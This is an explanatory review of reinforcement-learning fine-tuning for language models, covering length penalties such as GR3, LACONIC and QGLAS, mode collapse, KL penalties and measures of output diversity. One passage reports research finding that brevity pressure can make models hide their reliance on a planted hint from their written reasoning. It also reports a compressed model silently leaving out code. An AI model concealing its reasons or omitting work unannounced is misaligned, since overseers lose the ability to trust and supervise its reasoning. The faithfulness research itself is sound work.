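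Halving the added penalty would make the short wrong answer's advantage slightly negative, but it would not help if all four responses were wrong. Their rewards would then differ only by the penalty, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the strength of the penalty would cancel out. Whether the penalty is 0.2 or 0.0002 per thousand tokens, the 500-token answer gets +1.23 and the 7,500-token answer gets −1.23. On problems it can't yet solve, the model therefore learns only to write shorter answers. This may be why, in the researchers' comparison, an added penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, while the task reward kept rising with a multiplied penalty.

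When the reward is 0 or 1, multiplying it by a length penalty is equivalent to penalizing only correct answers. The two methods differ when the reward is graded, as in RLHF, where answers aren't marked correct or incorrect. Applying the penalty only above a quality threshold led to lower task rewards than plain GRPO at every threshold tried, and responses became shorter than the starting model's. Multiplication needs no threshold because the penalty's effect grows with the reward.

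This method needs rewards that are never negative. A factor of 0.67 turns a reward of −1 into −0.67, so a longer bad answer would be penalized less than a shorter one. In the RLHF experiments, the researchers therefore compared each score with that of a reference answer and converted the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the reward by a length penalty still causes a conflict when every answer in a group is correct. The group's advantages must average zero, so some correct answers get negative advantages based only on their length. Making α smaller doesn't help, for the same reason as before. GR3 leaves these groups out of training. It uses the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage.

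### What GR3 achieved

On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 44.0% with GR3 and 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 for plain GRPO. It also did slightly better on MATH-500, 88.7% against 87.2%, with less than half as many tokens. The results for larger models and other tasks were mostly similar:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 39.4% (14,032 tokens) | 44.7% (12,540) | 46.9% (8,582) |
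| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7% (11,496) | 42.4% (10,956) | 41.6% (7,504) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

The last three rows are for RLHF, where plain GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers. The two results for Qwen3-4B show how a judge's preference for longer answers can hide a decline in quality. Plain GRPO greatly raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, which was scored with a length correction. GR3 raised both scores. During RLHF with GR3, the average answer grew longer and then shorter, so GR3 didn't simply hold the model to its old length.

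The reason GR3 beats plain GRPO in maths is less clear, because the checker there doesn't favour longer answers. The researchers suggest that long responses spread the reward over many tokens that contribute little, so the model learns more about the steps that matter from shorter ones. They didn't test this directly.

The paper also compares GR3 with four other methods for shortening answers, and GR3 has the highest accuracy on AIME 2024. However, the results for the other methods come from models that other teams had already trained and released, so the comparison mixes the effect of the penalty with the effects of training data and settings. Some of those models also used far fewer tokens. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DLER, which sets a fixed threshold, reached 49.5% with 3,272 tokens, while GR3 reached 60.1% with 7,923. A developer who pays for every token might prefer DLER.

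### A penalty that adjusts itself

The right strength for a penalty changes during training, since answers that are too long at first may later fit. In LACONIC, the developer picks a budget B for the average length, and the algorithm adjusts the strength λ. Each response receives

reward = R − λ × max((ℓ − B) / B, 0)

After each batch, λ changes by

η × (average length / B − 1)

where η is a small step size. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and a batch averages 3,000, λ rises by half of η. If the batch averages 1,500, λ falls by a quarter of η. Once λ reaches zero, training is ordinary GRPO until the answers grow again.

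This is still an added penalty, but two details limit the harm. Answers within the budget incur no penalty, so a wrong answer of 500 tokens has no advantage over a wrong answer of 1,900. Also, λ cannot exceed B / (ℓ_cap − B), where ℓ_cap is the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 and a cap of 4,000, λ is at most 1, so a correct answer that reaches the cap scores at least 1 − 1 = 0, and no wrong answer can score above 0.

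When Liu and colleagues let the penalty continue below the budget, so that the model was rewarded for every token it saved, the answers shrank to almost nothing early in training and the reward dropped sharply. The model later recovered, but it ended with slightly lower accuracy and longer answers than when the penalty stopped at the budget (3,281 tokens against 2,119).

The researchers then compared LACONIC with other methods on four maths benchmarks, starting from DeepScaleR. One of the other methods, ThinkPrune, tightens a length limit over several rounds.

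| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% |
| GRPO with a 4,000-token cap | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | 22.0% |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 25.1% |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 | 32.7% |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 35.0% |
| LACONIC, budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% |

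LACONIC halved response length and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. Accuracy on AIME fell by four points, as one would expect if hard problems need the tokens. Lowering the budget to 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy by another 6.7 points on AIME but by less than two on MATH. Because the budget applies to average length, a model can use more tokens on hard problems, but the penalty for exceeding the budget is the same on every problem. LACONIC's experiments cover only maths training, so its performance in conversation or coding is unknown.

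### When quality comes in degrees

In open-ended tasks such as advice and creative writing, several responses often get nearly the same score, so even a multiplicative penalty can change which one training favours. For example, if one answer scores 0.82 with 1,500 tokens and another scores 0.80 with 1,000, GR3 with α = 0.3 changes their scores to 0.60 and 0.65. The better answer's advantage changes from positive to negative.

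Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, counted such reversals. They applied GR3 to stored responses under three sources of graded reward, and an average of 11.7% of the advantages changed sign. Only 0.3% did when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

Their own method, QGLAS, computes the advantages from quality alone and only then takes length into account. It works in three steps:

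1. Among the responses with a positive advantage, it finds the average length.
2. It adds a bonus to the advantage of each of these responses that is shorter than that average. All the other advantages stay as they were.
3. It makes the bonus large when the favoured responses have similar scores, and small when quality already separates them.

This method cannot change the sign of any advantage. It therefore doesn't reward bad answers for being short or directly penalize good answers for being long, although it may reinforce long good answers less than shorter good ones.

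The researchers compared QGLAS with GR3 and with the length control in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano model. According to them, NVIDIA's 2025 technical report describes a length adjustment relative to the group and an extra bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. They tuned all three methods to shorten answers by about 30% compared with training on quality alone. On Qwen3-4B, quality-only training raised the average score from 20.5 to 32.0. QGLAS reached 32.3, while GR3 and NVIDIA's method reached 29.2 and 29.1. Results were similar on GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model.

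GR3 appeared to lose almost no quality in its developers' own RLHF experiments, but those used α = 0.00133. To get the 30% reduction, Weng and colleagues set α to 0.3, about 225 times as high and probably well above what GR3's calibration would have chosen. The comparison shows that GR3 loses quality at that setting, which doesn't contradict its earlier results at a lower α.

Sign reversals explain part of the loss. When the researchers set each reversed advantage to zero during GR3 training, the model kept 87% of the quality gain instead of 76%, at nearly the same length. A version of QGLAS with a fixed bonus preserved the signs but still kept only 82%.

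### Is there a best length?

If answers can be too long as well as too short, a penalty might improve accuracy instead of costing it. The peak in accuracy that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found at intermediate lengths suggests that it sometimes does. One of the penalties in that study, ALP, depends on how easy the problem is:

reward = R − β × ℓ × (share of the group's responses that are correct)

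with a minimum share of 1/G for a group of G responses. In a group of 16 with two correct answers, each token costs an eighth of what it would cost if all 16 were correct.

The clearest gain from a length penalty was in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on AIME 2024. It scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens with the best ALP setting, compared with 19.5% using more than 12,000 tokens with no penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also did best at an intermediate length, in both maths and code. The penalty didn't help a third model, with 1.7 billion parameters, which did as well or slightly better without it than with the best penalty setting.

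The researchers sampled many answers to each problem to find out why accuracy stopped rising. As responses grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more and more problems, but individual responses disagreed with it more often. For example, if four of ten responses give the correct answer and the other six give six different wrong ones, the most common answer is correct, but a user who sees a single response will get a wrong answer 60% of the time.

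The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who takes a majority vote over many samples may benefit from longer reasoning than someone who reads only one. Most studies of length penalties report accuracy from single samples, which would underestimate how much a penalty lowers the accuracy of a majority vote.

The researchers tried several kinds of penalty on only one model, and accuracy there followed roughly the same curve with all of them. This is somewhat at odds with the large differences between designs in the GR3 and LACONIC experiments. One possible reason is that the penalties in this comparison were all relatively careful. Two apply only to correct answers, and none was a plain per-token penalty applied at full strength to every failed attempt.

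### What else changes

A length limit can also interfere with another part of the reward. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on hard maths problems, with rewards for partial progress. Each response was split into steps wherever the model wrote "###", a marker that appeared in 98.3% of its responses before training. A second model scored the text up to each marker against a reference solution, and the Qwen3 model earned credit for changes in that score, much as in Delta. Responses longer than 16,384 tokens received a reward of 0.

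The responses lengthened steadily until many of them hit the limit, then shortened sharply. By the end of training, a large share had at most one of the step markers on which the step rewards depended. A response without markers counts as a single step with no earlier score to compare it with, and the method's formula gives it an advantage of zero.

Xiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limit, because the markers survived in a run without one. That run also used a different version of the model, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

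Length penalties that work as intended may also change how a model approaches other tasks. After GRPO training on maths with a penalty on long correct answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy at counting the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text containing exactly one fell from 94% to 84%. Before training, the model checked the text word by word. In half of its failures after training, it checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. Telling it to go step by step restored the word-by-word method.

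In a coding task, a more heavily compressed version of the model had to turn one part of a program into a separate function and return the whole program. It made the change but often left out the code that came after it. When the task also required an edit further down, the model continued and made that edit. Nothing in its reasoning indicated that it would leave anything out.

A more serious worry is that a model under pressure to be brief will leave its real reasons out of its reasoning, making it harder to supervise. One test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and measures how often the model's written reasoning mentions relying on the hint when the model switches to the hinted answer. Arora and Zanette found that length penalties made models mention the hint less. Later tests on three small models, including Qwen3-4B, counted only reasoning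 that used the hint to justify the answer. By that measure, the models disclosed their reliance on the hint more often as their answers got shorter.

Part of the difference comes from how each measure defines honesty. A response that mentions the professor's opinion, promises to think independently and then gives the professor's answer counts as honest by the first measure but not by the second. Length alone doesn't account for the increase, since the penalised Qwen3-4B was more open than the original even in responses of the same length. Nobody has a convincing explanation for that. The models were small, and their answers kept at least about 15% of their original length. A model with almost no room to reason would have little chance to mention a hint.

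## Why does maximising reward concentrate a model on one answer?

Expected reward is the average score of a model's possible responses, weighted by how often the model gives each one. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so the policy with the highest expected reward gives the top-scoring response every time. Suppose a reward model scores three names for a grey cat: Smokey 0.90, Ash 0.89 and Misty 0.80. A policy that gives each name a third of the time has an expected reward of about 0.86, and one that always gives Smokey has an expected reward of 0.90. Replacing Smokey with Ash even occasionally lowers the average slightly.

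Korbak and colleagues point out that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent this concentration. Even if training sampled every possible response equally often, the best policy would still produce only Smokey. They concede that a user may want only the best output in tasks such as translation. But a model's spread of outputs also indicates its uncertainty, and methods that compare many samples often do better than taking the single most probable output.

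When several responses share the top score, as correct answers to a maths problem usually do, any policy that gives only those responses earns the maximum expected reward. Dymetman (2026) stresses in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the original model's full range of correct answers. Maximising expected reward therefore allows collapse among equally good answers but doesn't require it, and whether it happens depends on the path that training takes.

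### How one right answer pulls ahead of another

Take a question with three possible answers, and suppose the model holds a score z for each. The probability of an answer is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all three, a formula known as the softmax. A policy-gradient step changes each score by

step size × probability × advantage

The probability appears because training reinforces an answer only when the model samples it, and the model samples high-probability answers more often. Here the expected reward is 0.7, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.3 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.7.

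| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in score, step size 1 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.15 | 0.560 |
| B (right) | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.06 | 0.205 |
| C (wrong) | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.235 |

A and B are equally good, but the odds of A over B rise from 2.5 to about 2.7.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* builds its argument on this effect. For very small steps, it proves that

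rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × A_i − p_j × A_j

where p is an answer's probability and A its advantage. The paper concludes that a small lead feeds on itself, that the odds grow exponentially, and that collapse is inevitable. With equal rewards, the growth is slower than that. The advantage of a right answer equals the model's error rate, which shrinks as the model improves. If one follows the equation from the example above, the odds develop like this:

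| Accuracy | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.8 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 29 |

The odds have no upper limit, so endless training would leave only A. But a model whose training stops at 99% accuracy still gives B about once in eleven answers.

Training can also favour a common answer over a better but rarer one. Suppose an answer with probability 0.6 earns a reward of 0.9, another with probability 0.1 earns 1, and the rest earn 0. The first step raises the common answer's logit by 0.156 and the better answer's by only 0.036. Later updates favour the better answer once the zero-reward answers are rare, but by then the model may hardly ever sample it.

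The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate score for every answer. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so reinforcing one also changes the scores of others. The proof also doesn't cover runs with an entropy bonus or KL penalty, because adding either changes the objective. The paper nonetheless states that the result holds with any such bonus or penalty, provided the objective remains expected reward.

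When rewards are equal, the goal of maximising expected reward probably does not cause the concentration either. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyse an idealised update that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. They prove that it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so in the example A would stay 2.5 times as likely as B. The drift towards A therefore comes from following the gradient with respect to the model's scores. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, also attributes collapse to the update. It proposes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement, because advantages fall to zero once the model's predictions match the rewards.

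### Dividing the reward by the answer's probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a repair called inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its current probability. This cancels the probability in the update, and an answer's score then changes by

r_i − p_i × (sum of the rewards of all possible answers)

per unit step. In the three-answer example the rewards add up to 2. The change is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 for A, +0.6 for B and −0.6 for C, so the rarer right answer catches up. The researchers prove that, under the same simplifying assumptions, the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. A and B end at 50% each and C disappears.

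Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward works well when a checker gives only 0 or 1, but less well when rewards are graded. If one excellent answer scores 1 and a hundred poor ones score 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets only 9% of the probability.

The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an answer's probability from its share of the group. Suppose five of eight responses give A, two give B and one is wrong. Each A response gets a reward of 1 / (5/8) = 1.6, each B response gets 4 and the wrong response gets 0. The group's mean reward is 2, so B has a positive advantage and A has a negative one, although A is correct. A minimum on the estimated share keeps very rare answers from producing huge rewards.

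In one small test, an agent moved across a grid to either of two equally rewarded endpoints. Thirty-five paths led to the first and seven to the second, so an agent that used every path equally often would reach the first 83% of the time. An agent trained with GRPO reached both endpoints early in training but later reached the first nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus. With inverse scaling, the agent kept reaching both at similar rates, though it still used only a few paths to each.

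The researchers also trained Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on puzzles that have a known list of valid answers. They sampled the model repeatedly and measured the share of that list it produced. FlowRL is an earlier method that also aims to match probabilities to rewards.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
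| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but they depend on the settings. The 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum share. Groups of four reached 17.6%, hardly better than GRPO, and larger groups didn't consistently help. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, the method found 1,478 good candidates for one task where the standard method found about one. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because GX-Chen and colleagues found 5,433 with the standard method on a version of the same task, though they must have used a larger budget.

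The method also needs a way to tell when two responses count as the same answer, which is easy for a causal graph but hard for an essay. It does not work directly with PPO, whose updates rely on a value network instead of counts within a group.

### What a KL penalty preserves and what it magnifies

With a KL penalty, the objective has exactly one best policy, so it no longer gives the same score to every split of probability among equally good answers. For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman proves that as β shrinks, this policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In the three-answer example, if the reference model has the starting probabilities, A would end at 71% and B at 29%, which keeps the odds at 2.5.

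Nevertheless, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the penalised objective leads to collapse by design. Their first reason is that it magnifies small reward gaps. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. At β = 0.04, which *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports was the original setting in the training library TRL, the factor is still about 12. If the reference model offers two cat names equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy chooses that name 92% of the time at β = 0.04 and 99.995% at β = 0.01. A reward model's scores for two good names could easily differ by that much for reasons that don't matter to users.

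If the reference model prefers the lower-scoring answer, there is one value of β at which the two come out equal:

β = reward gap / log(reference odds)

If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the less likely answer has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimum makes them equally likely when β is 0.1 / log 4, or about 0.072. A higher β favours the answer that was more likely under the reference model, and a lower β favours the one with the higher reward. The two answers get similar shares only when β is close to this value, which differs from one pair of answers to the next.

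GX-Chen and colleagues' second reason is that equally rewarded answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, so a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one. They call a policy diverse only if every high-scoring answer has a high probability, so an optimum that leaves a correct answer rare isn't diverse by their definition. But the reference model isn't diverse by that definition either, so this reason shows only that the optimum preserves an existing lack of variety, which is a weaker criticism than saying it causes collapse.

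*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves this only in the sense that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model might give, a standard that even a probability of one in 22,000 meets.

Real training can concentrate a model more than the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. The untrained model preferred 1. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one number. This was 1 in most runs, which implies that it was sometimes 2. The optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards 1 should stay more likely at every β.

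In theory, developers could avoid much of the magnification by choosing a larger β. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Dymetman calculates that a model that starts at 10% accuracy can reach 90% with a β of about 0.23, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by just 1.6. In *PrAg-PO*'s experiments, however, a β of 0.04 delayed collapse but kept accuracy well below that of the paper's own method.

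### Is reverse KL the cause?

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. For a policy π and a target distribution T, the two versions are

- reverse KL: the average of log(π / T) over responses sampled from π
- forward KL: the average of log(T / π) over responses sampled from T

Reverse KL is large if the policy gives responses that are rare under the target. Forward KL is large if the policy rarely gives responses that are common under the target.

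Reverse KL can't be the general explanation for collapse, although many researchers blame it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, describes GRPO and similar methods as prone to collapse because they minimise reverse KL. But RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that maximising reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π_best, the optimal policy, only when the objective includes the usual KL penalty. Many developers of reasoning models leave that penalty out.

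Where the penalty is present, the claim depends on what the model can represent. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates the reverse KL exactly for a target made of separate clusters and a model that can reproduce only one of them. It equals −log(weight of the chosen cluster). With weights of 70% and 30%, the reverse KL is 0.36 for the first cluster and 1.20 for the second, so minimising it favours the first, with no further penalty for ignoring the other. If the model can represent both clusters, its reverse KL reaches zero only when it reproduces both in the right proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a small policy that has a separate score for each of 100 tokens.

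Dymetman replies that a model that writes one token at a time can easily memorise a single correct answer, but giving every correct answer its proper share of probability requires coordinating choices across the whole text. For some simple checkers, researchers have proved that no such model can match the target exactly. If models are limited in this way, a small β would favour policies that are nearly always right, and the easiest of those to represent give only a few answers. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

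Dymetman tested the prediction on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of third token depended only on the second, so the policy couldn't represent the target. It put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1.

Even this limited policy can do better than the second result. A policy that picks a first token and copies it twice is always correct. If it picks 0, 1 and 2 in proportion to the base model's probabilities for 000, 111 and 222, it also has a lower KL divergence from that model than a policy that only writes 000. It therefore scores higher on the penalised objective at every β, but gradient ascent evidently got stuck before finding it. Dymetman reports a similar failure in a policy without the restriction. Starting from a solution for a larger β made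 that collapse much less severe, which again suggests that the path of training contributes to it.

Minimising forward KL to the target kept more variety in this test, but the resulting policy was right only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. A limited model may be unable to both cover the correct answers and avoid wrong ones.

Replacing the penalty with its forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is a different change. As GX-Chen and colleagues show, it doesn't make training minimise a forward KL to any fixed target. The new optimum is

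π_best(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded answers still keep their reference odds. For two answers that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, the two formulas give these odds:

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | more than 10^43 | 200 |

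Under both the reverse and forward KL penalties, the model favours one answer more strongly as β falls, so GX-Chen and colleagues are right that reverse KL isn't the only cause of concentration. But the odds of that answer grow exponentially in 1/β under the reverse penalty and only about in proportion to 1/β under the forward one, so the choice of penalty matters more than their emphasis on other factors suggests.

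Experimental results are mixed on whether forward KL helps. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) recommends replacing reverse KL to protect variety. However, *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) found that forward KL put probability on irrelevant responses, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better maths results with reverse KL.

### Sampling noise that adds up

Random sampling can narrow a policy even when every response earns the same reward. Huang and colleagues study a model that repeatedly writes responses and trains on them, with a reward of 1 for each. The average update is zero because the samples come from the model's own distribution. But any single batch contains slightly too many of some answers and too few of others, and the model trained on that batch generates the next one, so these deviations can accumulate.

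Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. A chance imbalance moves it to 60/40 or 40/60, and either way the entropy falls to 0.97 bits. From 60/40, another move of the same size leads to 70/30 or back to 50/50, and the average entropy of these two outcomes is 0.94 bits. Entropy therefore keeps falling on average, even though individual steps can restore variety.

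Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy can't rise in this self-imitation training if entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along each possible update, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, as in the example, but it may not be concave in a large network's parameters. The proof also doesn't cover reinforcement learning with a real reward.

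In a sharper test, the researchers gave every response a reward of −1. The theory predicts that entropy will still fall on average, through rare but steep drops, even though common answers receive the most punishment, which might be expected to raise entropy. The researchers observed such drops.

The evidence for ordinary reinforcement learning is less direct. PPO and GRPO subtract an expected score from the reward, which makes updates less noisy. Huang and colleagues found that runs that subtracted an expected score lost less entropy than a run that didn't, and reached a similar reward. This fits the theory, but the subtraction also changes which responses the update pushes down.

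Noise would explain why some of the runs in the experiment with 1 and 2 settled on the number that was initially less likely. It also puts rare answers at a disadvantage. A correct answer with a probability of 2% is missing from 85% of groups of eight. When it is missing, GRPO can't reinforce it directly, and increases in the probability of the answers that did appear tend to make it less likely.

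### Lower entropy without less variety

Some of the entropy that a model loses in training comes simply from making fewer mistakes. For a checker that marks answers right or wrong, Huang and colleagues split the entropy for a prompt into

H = h(ρ) + ρ × H_right + (1 − ρ) × H_wrong

where ρ is the model's accuracy, h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, and the other two terms measure variety among right and wrong responses. This is an exact identity. In their experiments with a small Qwen model, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of right ones.

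Suppose a model has two equally likely right answers (1 bit of entropy) and sixteen equally likely wrong ones (4 bits). Its total entropy is 3.5 bits at 50% accuracy and about 1.8 bits at 90%, although the model still gives both right answers equally often.

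## How much variety is lost in practice, and is the reward the cause?

Fine-tuning can remove well over half of the variety in a model's answers, but most of that loss often comes from stages other than reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of fine-tuning. The finished chat model kept 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the reasoning model kept 38%. Nearly all of the loss came before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and DPO.

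Such figures depend on what counts as variety. Two measures can move in opposite directions on the same set of answers.

### What each measure misses

The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct phrases, usually one to five words long, corrected for answer length. "The cat slept all day" and "Our pet dozed from dawn to dusk" share no words, so they count as varied even though they mean the same thing. On story prompts, the Olmo 3 reasoning model scored higher than the base model for distinct phrases (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety in meaning (0.20 versus 0.54).

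To measure variety in meaning, researchers use an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compute the similarity of each pair of answers, where 1 means identical, and subtract the average from 1. This method recognizes paraphrases as similar, but a shared topic or style also makes answers look alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas.

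Embeddings can also spread out without many new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, then asked again after telling them to write as a poet known for startling images. By one measure, the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The labelling model left more of the new metaphors unclassified, so the 4.0 is less certain.

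A third measure uses a language model to check whether statements in one answer contradict or follow from statements in another. It can detect when similarly worded answers reach opposite conclusions, but it can't distinguish a range of views from inconsistency.

The entropy of final answers is easy to compute when a program can extract them. But if a maths problem has one right answer, all of this entropy comes from mistakes. A model that uses three valid methods and always gets the right result has an answer entropy of zero. Pass@k also misses differences in method, because sixteen copies of one correct solution score the same as sixteen different correct solutions. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k when there are few possible answers.

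### Before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on summarising Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety both among summaries of the same post and across different posts, using one summary per post. The table gives their results for a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Higher scores mean more variety, and the contradiction score is negative when agreement outweighs contradiction.

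| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Variety in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, this model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as before. The smallest OPT model also lost some variety across posts, where its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.73 to 0.63. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model also lost much of the variety among its summaries of the same post on the first two measures, but not on the third.

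Kirk and colleagues also tested the reward model without reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 summaries from the SFT model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On the first two measures, LLaMA summaries chosen this way varied across posts about as much as ordinary SFT summaries or more. RLHF with the same reward model reduced this variety slightly, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the reduction. But picking the best of 16 may optimize for the reward less strongly than a full PPO run does.

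The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF on general instructions. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers, so this result doesn't show that RLHF preserved variety on those instructions.

### Which stage removes the variety?

The Olmo 3 models make it possible to separate the stages, because their developers released a checkpoint after each one. Karouzos and colleagues compared three routes from the same base model:

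- The reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million worked examples by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The chat model started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, learned from answers from a wider range of sources, and then went through the same two stages.
- Six further models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and removed the reasoning text before comparing them. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

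| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The chat model's SFT stage restored a median of 40% of the variety that the reasoning model's SFT had removed, so training on broader examples can restore some of the variety a model has lost. The measured losses may be somewhat understated, because the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, and the base model would give more varied answers at its recommended setting of 1.0.

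The last row suggests that reinforcement learning causes little of the loss, but its six models also learned much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of school maths problems on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning model. A run that barely changes a model's accuracy may not change its variety much either. Reinforcement learning also caused large losses on particular tasks, which the average does not show. On GSM8K, it reduced the chat model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, probably because the reward concentrated the chat model on the most common correct method.

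### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

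Jiang and colleagues compare finished models with each other, not with their own base versions, so their study can't show that reinforcement learning made the models alike. They suggest the developers may have used overlapping data or text written by other models.

The similarity scores are also hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated prompts had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but in a revised version of their paper they warn that this range only shows the scale and is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same question therefore explains some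 of the similarity, but not all of it.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 such answers from 43 of the original study's models. The river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers were still highly concentrated.

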